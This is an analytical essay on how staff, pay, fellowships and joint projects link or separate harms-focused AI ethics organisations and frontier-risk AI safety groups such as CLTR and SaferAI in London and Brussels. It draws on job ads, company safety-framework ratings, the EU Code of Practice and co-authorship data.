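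Of the three, only Whittlestone, with her roadmap for the Ada Lovelace Institute, had clearly worked on the ethics of AI. So CLTR and SaferAI have hired people who knew about present harms, but from public bodies and universities. These careers also count against one explanation for the zeros in the table, that frontier-risk employers hire only people who have specialised in extreme risks from the start. SaferAI gave its top policy job to somebody from social policy. A researcher at AlgorithmWatch who had spent five years on automated welfare decisions would seem at least as close to SaferAI's subject.

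### Policy work at CLTR

Job advertisements from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) are better evidence of its staff's daily work than biographies are. Its *AI Policy Manager/Senior AI Policy Manager* advertisement divides the job into about 60% policy development, 25% dealing with government and 15% work for the wider team. Its *Biosecurity Policy Manager* advertisement, with a January 2026 deadline, has the same split.

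Policy development starts with choosing a problem. According to the biosecurity advertisement, the successful applicant will rank projects by the size of the risk and by "importance, neglectedness and tractability", a test common in effective altruism. For example, a new policy manager might have three months to spend on one of two projects. The first would slightly improve a rule that several other think tanks already work on. The second concerns a gap in the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which few people have studied and a single regulation might close. The DNA project ranks higher under this test, even if the first problem affects more people this year.

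This differs from the training at the harms-focused organisations, where projects often begin with people a system has already affected. The difference is in emphasis, since the Ada Lovelace Institute must also choose between projects and CLTR consults people outside its field. But someone who has practised one method for several years will judge which topics deserve a report differently from someone who has practised the other.

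Policy managers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) do familiar policy work. They interview experts, run workshops, review the literature and turn the results into recommendations. They also arrange and lead meetings with officials, comment on government plans and answer urgent requests for analysis. A useful answer may be a two-page explanation of which of three options an official should reject. For example, CLTR sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks (dangers that build up over time) and briefed Labour representatives on how government should organise risk management.

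It recommended a version of the "three lines" model, which comes from business and banking. The people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team sets standards and checks on them, and independent auditors examine both. In a ministry that uses AI, this would mean that the team that bought a system was not the only one judging whether it was safe. A harms-focused researcher could make the same proposal after studying a failed welfare algorithm.

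CLTR also worked with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, to write *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for UK policymakers. The Turing Institute helped to set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, so staff on both the ethics and frontier-risk sides have had a common partner in London.

None of this is training for complete beginners. The AI policy post called for experience in research, policy or advocacy, and the ability to build relationships with officials and parliamentarians independently. CLTR's more junior vacancies in June 2026 were for two operations associates, and its *Operations Associate* listing warns that the job is probably wrong for anyone whose goal is "to move into policy research". A graduate who wants to do policy research at CLTR therefore has to learn the basics elsewhere first.

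### The proposal for AI incident reporting

CLTR's proposal for reporting AI incidents is a good example of what its policy staff produce, though it overlaps with AI ethics more than most of CLTR's work. It appeared shortly before the July 2024 general election, when CLTR hoped to influence the next government, according to Verdict.

Shaffer Shane's summary in *AI incident reporting* begins with aviation and medicine, where authorities collect reports of accidents and near misses, look for causes and pass on the lessons. Britain had no comparable system for AI, although news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. Without one, the government would learn of new kinds of failure from newspapers or not at all.

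Reporting would show regulators what goes wrong when people use AI, so that they could correct their rules. It would also help the authorities respond quickly to a major incident and investigate it afterwards, and give AISI and the government's central team on AI risk early warnings of larger harms.

Shaffer Shane then identifies incidents that the government might miss:

- failures in highly capable general-purpose models, including both discrimination and agents that pursue the wrong goals;
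- failures in the government's own systems, such as wrongly withdrawn benefits or wrongly marked exams;
- deliberate misuse, for instance in disinformation campaigns or the development of biological weapons;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, to which people may confide a great deal.

The first recommendations are steps the government could take without new legislation. It should record incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by adding them to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. It should ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are. The science ministry should build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a trial database.

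An invented case shows how the parts would work together. A department's software misreads a redesigned form and starts suspending disability payments. The department files a report next to the system's existing public entry. Analysts at the science ministry notice that a city council using the same supplier's software has reported a similar problem, and they warn other customers. An investigation then traces the fault to the software's underlying general-purpose model, so the analysts inform AISI, which can test whether the model misreads other documents. Without the reports, each office might have treated its errors as a local problem.

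The scheme depends on people reporting their own mistakes. A department that expects bad headlines has a reason to call a failure a minor technical fault, and a company may also fear lawsuits. Shaffer Shane leaves incentives to the consultation with regulators and experts, which is reasonable for a first proposal but puts off the hardest part. The figure of 10,000 incidents is only a rough guide, because it reflects what journalists noticed and chose to cover. It doesn't show whether AI became more or less dangerous per use.

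The proposal could almost have come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose own study of evaluations recommended incident reporting. CLTR's remit shows most clearly in the proposal's aim of early warning. A wrongly suspended payment matters in itself, but in this scheme it is also evidence about what a more capable system might do later. CLTR moved further in that direction in September 2025 with a report on whether Britain could cope with AI emergencies such as disrupted infrastructure. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the report.

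### How SaferAI rates a company

SaferAI's training is more technical, and its most visible product is its ratings of AI developers. Raters read a company's frontier safety framework and score the commitments in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure in enough detail to follow it.

The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of them asks whether the company has stated its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, for each kind of danger. This might be an amount of economic damage for cyber-attacks, or a number of deaths for biological weapons. The company can also describe a scenario it would not accept.

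A rater looks for such a statement in the framework, copies out the relevant words and picks one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that never mentions the subject gets 0%. One that mentions it with almost no detail gets 10%, and a decent account with important gaps gets 50%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", because outsiders can't hold a company to a possibility. The rater then explains the score in writing and suggests an improvement. Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

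One researcher made the initial scores for three of the four groups of criteria and another did the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency between companies. The criteria have different weights within each group, but the four groups count equally. Anthropic's overall score is therefore the plain average of its four group scores:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, published as 34%

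| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
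| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding, since aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Companies will find that comparison harder to dismiss, because each commitment has already been made by at least one competitor.

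Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Meta and Google DeepMind are about a point apart, and one changed judgement on a heavily weighted criterion could reverse their order. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it looked at much more than the frameworks. G42's third place also warrants caution because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The scores are also becoming outdated. For example, Anthropic's is for a May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

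The larger weakness is that rating a company's promises can miss what it does. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. Conversely, a company with careful engineers and a vague document would be rated lower than its practices deserve. SaferAI accepts this limit so that outsiders can check its scores line by line.

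A junior who works on the ratings learns to read corporate documents sceptically, distinguish duties from aspirations and defend a score in writing. Those skills would carry over to AlgorithmWatch's work on platforms. But the companies' frameworks mostly concern weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI, so a rater could become expert in them without ever assessing whether a model discriminates.

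### Risk models and technical standards

SaferAI also tries to quantify AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyber-attacks.

The modellers first choose specific scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a particular kind of target. They estimate the harm that would occur without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use at each stage of an attack. Then they estimate how much AI would help attackers at each stage, using a model's scores on hacking tests as an indicator of its ability. Experts supply estimates, and the modellers also try generating them with language models.

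The arithmetic is simple in a small invented example. Twenty criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success costs the victim £1 million. The expected annual loss is:

20 × 5 × 0.10 × £1 million = £10 million

AI then lets each group make eight attempts and raises the success rate to 15%:

20 × 8 × 0.15 × £1 million = £24 million

The loss is 2.4 times as high. If the experts can only agree that the new success rate lies between 12% and 30%, the estimated loss could be anything from £19 million to £48 million. SaferAI handles this uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a set of linked quantities, each with a range of likely values that depends on the others. A computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and calculates the spread of the totals.

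Such a model can help experts find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who differ over whether AI makes cybercrime "much worse" may find they agree about the number of attacks and disagree only about the success rate. But the output is only as good as the judgements used to produce it. The least reliable step is probably predicting real attacks from test scores, since a test has a known answer and no defender who adapts. Readers may also overlook the range around the £24 million figure.

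Gealy co-leads the European standard on AI risk management at JTC 21, the committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits an international specification on benchmarking and red teaming for large language models. Campos has also taken part in the European and international standards bodies.

The work is largely drafting sentences that an auditor could check. For example, "The provider shall record the severity and likelihood of each risk it identifies" at least lets an auditor ask for the record, while "The provider shall manage risks appropriately" gives them nothing to look for. Companies, researchers and national standards bodies then argue over the wording, and a standard needs broad agreement to pass. The effort is worthwhile because once the European Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it can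 presume it meets the matching requirement of the Act.

This is also the part of SaferAI's work closest to present harms. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on welfare claims, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Anyone who drafts a risk management standard for the Act has to consider these risks. SaferAI also tells applicants about a Brussels workshop it co-hosted with the Ada Lovelace Institute, so a new recruit might meet harms-focused colleagues quite early.

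### Courses and fellowships that lead into these jobs

CLTR's policy posts ask for experience, so short courses and fellowships matter more than its own junior vacancies. Of the organisations that run them, GovAI appears most often. Moulange was a summer fellow there, and GovAI has listed Murray, Whittlestone and Hobbs as affiliates. That makes four of the thirteen people. However, an affiliation can come before or after a job, and it doesn't show that GovAI trained the person.

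GovAI's fellows include officials, academics, software engineers, lawyers and journalists as well as people early in their careers, according to its job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. The advertisement lists governments, leading AI companies, universities, and think tanks such as RAND and the Tony Blair Institute as places alumni have gone, but it names no harms-focused organisation and gives no figures. An employer trying to attract applicants will pick its most impressive examples, so it could easily leave out a few alumni at smaller charities. Jones's summer fellowship shows that GovAI has accepted at least one person from the harms-focused side.

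According to ERA, a fellowship on AI risk, Moulange managed its research on technical governance while he was a fellow at CLTR. ERA's fellows could therefore get to know someone at a possible employer before applying for a job, an advantage a junior at AlgorithmWatch would be unlikely to have.

ML4Good, a French-founded programme, teaches technical AI safety and governance to professionals and researchers. It has European Commission funding and has run more than 20 times worldwide, according to the CV of its founder, Segerie (2026). Public money might attract people who would not apply to a programme funded by effective altruists, but the number of courses does not show who took them. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, and Talos, which prepares people for jobs in European AI policy, do not appear in the careers described above.

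One teacher's career shows that the educational routes overlap. Elise Racine, a doctoral researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, was a teaching fellow at BlueDot Impact and became a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to MATS's *Elise Racine*. Her career suggests that AI safety programmes will employ people who study ethics. It is not a direct move, however, because a doctorate at a university ethics institute isn't a job at a harms-focused organisation.

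Personal contacts probably help too. CLTR encouraged readers to share its AI policy vacancy and offered £2,000, payable after probation, to anyone who referred the successful candidate. Many employers offer such bonuses, but a few fellowships supply a good share of the candidates in this field, so most of the people whom staff and readers know will have followed a similar path. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager* (2026) describes plans for a new biosecurity fellowship, which may let CLTR train newcomers itself, but only in biology.

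### Pay

Advertised salaries are higher on the frontier-risk side, judging by five London posts. The AI policy manager's advertisement has no year, but it uses AISI's current name and had a June deadline, so it dates from 2025 or 2026. The last row is for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of unsafe superintelligence.

| Employer and post | Date | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
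| Ada Lovelace Institute, researcher | November 2025 | from £41,767 |
| CLTR, AI policy manager or senior manager | 2025 or 2026 | £65,388–£93,723 |
| CLTR, biosecurity policy manager or senior manager | January 2026 | £70,000–£90,000 |
| CLTR, operations associate | June 2026 | about £55,000 |
| ControlAI, policy adviser | 2025 | £55,000–£85,000 |

The starting salary for CLTR's AI policy post was 57% higher than for the Ada Lovelace Institute's researcher post. Some of that gap must reflect seniority, since CLTR wanted someone who could already deal with officials independently. CLTR's operations post is a better comparison because it required no policy experience, and it still paid about a third more than the researcher's starting salary. Pay at ControlAI started at the same level as CLTR's operations post. CLTR adds £3,000 a year for training and £5,000 for wellbeing.

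Job security may matter as much to a junior. ControlAI's post and CLTR's operations jobs were permanent, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers had two-year contracts. CLTR also uses short contracts, and planned a twelve-month one for the manager of its biosecurity fellowship.

This salary comparison rests on only five advertisements, and no comparable salaries for AlgorithmWatch and SaferAI are available to extend it to Berlin or Paris. If the London gap is typical, harms-focused staff have a financial reason to move to frontier-risk organisations, and moving back would mean a pay cut. Yet the biographies record no direct moves from harms-focused to frontier-risk organisations. Higher pay may not be enough to attract people with other interests, or they may apply and lose to candidates who have completed a fellowship. CLTR's advertisement also asked for "strong motivation to reduce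 extreme AI risks", which an applicant from the Ada Lovelace Institute would find harder to demonstrate from past work than a former GovAI fellow would.

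## Joint papers, commissions and negotiations without a change of employer

People from the two traditions have written papers together and lobbied for the same thing in Brussels without changing employers. The clearest cases date from 2023 to 2025, and the same few people appear in several of them.

### An essay on AI companions

In January 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute published "Friends for sale", an essay by Jamie Bernardi about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Bernardi came from the frontier-risk side. The institute introduces him as an independent researcher who had worked with GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank on advanced AI. He had also co-founded BlueDot Impact and designed its AI safety course.

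In the essay's introduction, reprinted in Hoocup's *Related Articles*, Bernardi writes that Snapchat's My AI has more than 150 million users, Replika an estimated 25 million and the Chinese companion Xiaoice 660 million. Bernardi argues that public debate has not kept up and that the press mostly notices AI companions after a tragedy, such as the death of a child who used one. Because the companies profit from engagement, they offer endless attention, patience and empathy, much as social media companies offer what people can't resist more than what they need.

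Bernardi acknowledges possible benefits for mental health, then considers two kinds of harm. People who get used to an idealised companion may become worse at relationships with other people. Companions also tend to agree with whatever the user believes. If one product endorses the conflicting beliefs of millions of people, all of them might become less willing to compromise, which could damage social cohesion.

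The essay starts from a product already on sale, the people who use it and the company's reasons for designing it that way, as is typical of AI ethics. Sycophancy is also a standard subject in AI safety, where researchers study it as a flaw in models that developers train on human approval. Bernardi's interest in society-wide effects also came from his earlier work. As a GovAI winter fellow in 2024, he co-wrote a paper on how society can adapt to advanced AI, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*, and he continued the subject in his IAPS fellowship.

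The user numbers are weaker evidence than they look because they measure reach, and don't separate someone who tried My AI once from someone who confides in it every night. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) still uses one of them to estimate how much of Snapchat's traffic and revenue to count as companion use. It counts 18%, the share of users who talk to My AI (about 150 million out of 850 million). It credits the Ada Lovelace Institute for the data, which probably came from Bernardi's essay. A reader of the study would have no reason to think that anyone from the frontier-risk side was involved.

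The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, discussed the policy implications of its work on AI companions with several institutions, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. The lab belongs to the AI ethics tradition, so these discussions did not continue the contact that Bernardi's essay had created.

### Drug approval as a model for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) was an earlier and closer collaboration. It examined whether governments could oversee foundation models as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices. Merlin Stein, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, wrote it with Connor Dunlop, the institute's EU public policy lead, with input from Andrew Strait. Stein was an outside researcher, so his later post at AISI was not a move from the institute's staff.

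Much of the frontier-risk influence came through reading and consultation. Stein and Dunlop drew on *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and others, for three reasons why the most capable models are hard to govern: they may develop unexpected capabilities, the resulting risks can spread quickly, and developers have little chance of recalling a model after release. Anderljung also commented on their work, as did Deborah Raji, known for her research on auditing algorithms, and Sarah Myers West of AI Now. Myers West and Robert Trager of Oxford and GovAI were among the 20 interviewees.

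The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The highest, Class III, covers only about 2% of medical software and gets the most scrutiny. At certain points in development, which Stein and Dunlop call approval gates, the developer bears the burden of proving that the product is safe and effective enough to move to the next stage. A gate works best once the regulator can identify a risk but before it can spread.

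Their invented example is software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to take blood. The table shows this example at each of the FDA's five steps. Stein and Dunlop arranged their proposals by layer of the AI supply chain, from data to applications, so the pairing in the last column is approximate.

| FDA step | Blood-taking software | Nearest proposal for a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
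| Development | The developer settles the risk class and documents its data and algorithms | Developers notify the regulator of large training runs and document their data |
| Pre-clinical research | Drug developers test on animals; software can usually skip this step | Developers evaluate the model's capabilities and assess its risks |
| Clinical research | The FDA approves a plan, then 15 facilities try the software on 50 patients each | Outside auditors examine the model, perhaps with a limited trial in real conditions |
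| Review | FDA staff study the evidence, then approve the product or ask for more | A regulator decides whether the model may go on the market, and sector regulators review particular uses |
| Monitoring after release | The FDA checks a 1% sample of patient data every six months and may issue a recall | Developers report incidents and withdraw harmful models, and an ombudsman takes complaints |

The analogy is weakest at the review step. The blood-taking software has one purpose, so a trial can test it against a clear target of 98% accuracy. Nobody would know all of a foundation model's uses when its developer applied for approval. Stein and Dunlop give the example of a model that reinforces racial stereotypes. The fault may come from the training data, the developer's choices, who has access or what users ask for, and a test at a single approval stage could miss most of these. The FDA can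 regulate even medical software with many uses, because its dangers are well understood and all begin when the product reaches consumers. Foundation models have no agreed equivalent.

The FDA also handles physical danger better than unfairness, a serious limitation for an institute concerned with how people are treated. Stein and Dunlop cite a healthcare algorithm that misjudged Black patients' needs because it estimated them from past spending. They propose ideas from the harms-focused tradition in response, such as mandatory impact assessments and a role for affected people modelled partly on the FDA's patient representatives.

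The FDA's methods have other problems. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. About a quarter of the agency's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. Stein and Dunlop also left open whether anyone could recall a foundation model in practice. They acknowledged that they had interviewed few people, many of whom might strongly favour the FDA approach.

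Some people close to the project reached different conclusions. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* finds that the approach suits applications better than foundation models, whose possible harms may be impossible to list in advance. For foundation models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators treat systemic risk. Stein and Dunlop had used Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, he and Ezell argue that approval regulation would fit frontier AI risks badly if governments applied it simplistically.

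These objections weaken the case for a single approval gate for models much more than the case for access to information and monitoring after release. A regulator can require incident reports without first predicting every use of a model.

### Monitoring after release

Stein and Dunlop went on to study monitoring with Bernardi. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should collect information on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They expect the greatest benefit from linking all three.

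One scheme for monitoring AI use could serve both AI ethics and frontier-risk organisations without either having to change its priorities. Usage data might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems. If one of those systems disadvantages applicants with certain names, the same people could lose opportunities at every employer that uses it. Records from a single company would show only part of this problem. The same kind of data could show that critical infrastructure depends too heavily on one model, which is closer to a frontier-risk organisation's concerns.

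Stein and colleagues list data that governments could start requesting, including use by sector and region, how many minutes a model is unavailable, and how far applications let models use tools such as web browsers. They also discuss the obstacles: users expect privacy, companies guard commercial information, someone has to pay, and incident reports might teach criminals what works. They thank Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote CLTR's proposal for incident reporting, so they had some contact with a frontier-risk organisation as well.

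The item about tools later reappeared in government research. By March 2026 Stein was at AISI as well as Oxford, and his study tracked agent tools through public data instead of company records. He presents this as a way for regulators to monitor the tools agents use as well as what models write. The study is good evidence that an idea from the joint project reached AISI, though it arrived with Stein, who had moved there.

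It is harder to say whether the joint project helped Stein get the post. Strait, who had contributed to the first paper, also went to AISI and could have recommended him. But Stein was a doctoral researcher at Oxford who wrote about overseeing foundation models, so he would have been an obvious candidate anyway.

Neither of his co-authors, Bernardi and Dunlop, is known to have moved between the two kinds of organisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute published an essay by Bernardi three months after the monitoring paper, so working with Dunlop may have led to it, but the institute still described Bernardi as independent. Dunlop had come to the institute from EU public affairs. The OECD's undated profile, *Connor Dunlop*, still lists him as the institute's EU and global governance lead, a wider role. In 2025 the institute advertised for a head of EU and global AI governance, a very similar title.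 Dunlop may have left by then, or the institute may have added a more senior post.

### A workshop about who would write the rules

A workshop in Brussels is the only known event that a harms-focused and a frontier-risk organisation hosted together. SaferAI says on a recruitment page that it held the workshop with the Ada Lovelace Institute and Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, and that more than 50 people attended. SaferAI adds that its efforts helped build a coalition for including civil society in the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how companies that make general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act.

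The page is undated, but it calls the US AI Safety Institute Consortium "newly constituted", and the US government launched the consortium in February 2024. Drafting of the Code began on 30 September 2024. The workshop therefore probably took place in the spring or summer of that year, when a campaign about who should take part could still have made a difference.

Participation in the Code was uncertain at the time. The Act allowed the European AI Office, the Commission body in charge of the process, to invite model companies and national authorities to draw it up, while civil society could "support the process". In early 2024, in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, Dunlop said he expected an industry-led, voluntary code, which he thought was unlikely to hold companies to account. He wanted all relevant stakeholders to take part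 and the EU to make the results binding through further legislation.

SaferAI and the institute could agree on this without agreeing about which risks mattered most. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of limited agreement. The coalition got much of what it wanted on participation. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online plenary, from civil society and universities as well as industry. However, the Commission also arranged separate workshops for the companies with the chairs who led the drafting, and promised the other participants only high-level minutes.

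SaferAI's claim of success deserves some caution because it appears in an appeal to job applicants, and other groups also wanted a seat. The workshop may have helped organise people who already agreed with one another.

### Systemic risk and fundamental rights in the Code

Once drafting began, people from the two traditions disagreed over which risks every company with a very capable model would have to assess, a question the coalition had avoided. The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" covers both sides' concerns, since it includes serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

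The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. That draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyber-attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes how a later version moved the list of risks into the companies' commitments and separated safety measures from security measures. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies no longer had to assess the risk of discrimination in every case.

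Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards in the first. She objected that it covered fewer risks and seemed to weaken protection for whistleblowers. She thought the draft mostly collected what companies already did or had promised to do, so it would help them comply with the law but not raise standards much. She welcomed a mechanism for sharing information before release and changes that made it harder for a company to exempt itself from independent assessment.

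Marcus also defended regulating the models themselves. She compared them to car engines, for which a regulator sets safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses one. She said that only about 25 models would fall under the systemic-risk provisions, citing an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what developers spend on computing power for training.

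Most of this statement could have come from a frontier-risk organisation, since independent assessment, whistleblower protection and early information about new models would all help someone worried about catastrophic misuse. SaferAI's requests are less well documented. Its work on ratings and standards suggests that it wanted companies to define how much risk they would accept. The final Code does require them to set such criteria, but this doesn't prove that SaferAI's advice was the reason. Frontier-risk researchers were also directly involved in drafting the Code, since Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on companies' internal risk management.

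The final Code, published in July 2025, names four risks that companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion in deciding whether those risks are present. A developer must include biological weapons in its assessment, but it could consider discrimination and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The resulting choice of risks is closer to the frontier-risk agenda than to the harms-focused one.

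Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, has described the outcome more generously. According to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026), he told a conference in India that the Code addressed both existential risks and systemic risks to democracy and citizens' freedoms. The Code mentions both but does not give them equal weight.

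Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code just before the rules on general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025. Dunlop's wish for binding rules was only partly met. Signing is voluntary, but interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* expects companies that comply in another way to face closer scrutiny. OpenAI and Mistral signed early. Meta, one of the largest developers, refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. The Code also disappointed those who had wanted more from it.

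### The proposal to delay parts of the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would simplify several EU digital laws and postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Both sides had reason to object, because a delay would leave job applicants and benefit claimants without the Act's protection for longer and postpone the date when companies needed the risk management standards that SaferAI was helping to write.

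It is unclear whether these shared interests produced a joint statement. Open letters in Brussels can carry dozens of signatures, so a letter that both kinds of organisation signed could easily attract little notice. The AI Accountability Lab approached Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI part of the omnibus. But they discussed a possible workshop on AI companions, and no frontier-risk organisation appears in the lab's account.

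### Can contact replace staff movement?

Joint papers, commissions and negotiations have some advantages over a change of job. Nobody has to accept lower pay or a new subject, and each organisation can still speak for itself. For example, Marcus could publicly criticise a draft that frontier-risk researchers had worked on. The joint papers also carried specific ideas between the two fields, such as Anderljung and colleagues' account of why capable models are hard to govern.

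A new colleague brings more than ideas, however. Someone who spends two years at another organisation learns how it chooses projects, what it leaves out of a report and whom it calls before a vote, while a co-author mostly sees the work it is ready to share.

Dunlop's interview suggests that enough contact can change how people think. He told the European AI & Society Fund that social justice and digital rights organisations had taught him to keep people at the centre of his work. Without them, he said, it was easy to concentrate on the technology and treat its effects as inevitable. He learned this without working for those organisations, but they shared a funder with the Ada Lovelace Institute and campaigned on the same law. The institute has had much less known contact with frontier-risk organisations, and only SaferAI dealt with it as an organisation. Bernardi was independent and Stein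 was at a university, so neither needed a frontier-risk employer's approval to work with the institute.

The contact also did little for people early in their careers. None of the named participants was a junior employee at either kind of organisation. Some junior staff may have been among the 50 people at the Brussels workshop, but they would have learned far less in one afternoon than in a first job.

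## Whether separate career paths deepen the split

Published biographies show very few people crossing between harms-focused and frontier-risk organisations, and joint projects have rarely included junior staff. This separation might deepen the disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety, result from it, or share a common cause with it. The best evidence comes from studies of academic researchers, which show how far apart the two fields are much better than they show why.

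### Three explanations

Separate paths could deepen the split because people learn from those around them. A graduate who takes an AI safety course, wins a GovAI fellowship and joins CLTR learns the vocabulary of frontier risk. The people who review their papers and write their references had much the same training, the same few funders pay for their work, and most of their friends are colleagues. After five years they may know AlgorithmWatch's arguments mainly through other people's rebuttals. A graduate who went to AlgorithmWatch could know as little about CLTR's arguments. If this explanation is right, two graduates who start out agreeing could come to disagree because of where they worked.

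People may also choose a career path that matches views they already hold. Someone who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone might apply to SaferAI, while someone angry about biased welfare software might apply to AlgorithmWatch. If so, exchanging staff would change few minds.

Differences in funding and subject matter could also produce both the split and the separate career paths. Testing whether a model helps to build a weapon takes programmers and biologists, while finding out how claimants experience an automated benefits decision takes interviewers and lawyers. Different donors fund each kind of work. Even people who agreed about every risk would end up in different jobs, and their employers would still compete for ministers' attention.

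All three explanations could be partly true. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to survey people before their first job and again some years later. If their views were similar at the start and then diverged, the paths probably had an effect. If their views differed as much at the start as later, people had chosen paths that suited their existing views. A change in funding would test the third explanation. For example, if a large donor began to support both kinds of organisation and people then started to move between them, funding had probably been keeping them apart.

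A survey of this kind needs a comparison group, as an invented example shows. A fellowship on AI risk accepts half of its 200 applicants. Before the decision, 60% of each half think governments should put extreme risks first. Two years later, 80% of the fellows think so, but so do 70% of the rejected applicants, who have been reading the same news. The fellowship's apparent effect is:

(80 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 10 percentage points

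Looking at the fellows alone would have given an estimate of 20. Even the estimate of 10 could be too high if the selectors favoured applicants whose views were already changing, so the fairest comparison is between applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for either tradition.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between the two fields through joint papers. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics and safety. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check whether each paper belonged, which left 6,442.

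Each paper's score is its number of safety keyword matches divided by its total matches. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. Roytburg and Miller called papers with a score of 1 pure safety (2,874 papers), those with a score of 0 pure ethics (2,959), and everything in between mixed (609). They scored each author in the same way across all of that author's papers, and limited the author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

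Two authors are linked in this network if they have written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join two authors of the same kind, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

These figures need a baseline, because many links would stay inside a group even if researchers chose their co-authors at random. The middle column of this table shows a division of 1,000 links that is consistent with all three percentages, and the last column shows how the links would divide under random mixing.

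| Authors joined by the link | Links implied by the published figures | Links under random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 469 | 306 |
| Two ethics authors | 362 | 199 |
| One of each | 169 | 494 |

Every link has two ends, and in the middle column about 55% of the ends belong to safety authors and 45% to ethics authors. If the ends joined up at random, the share of links inside a group would be:

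0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51

The 83% of links that fall within a field should therefore be compared with the 51% expected under random mixing. Links between the fields are only about a third as common as they would be by chance.

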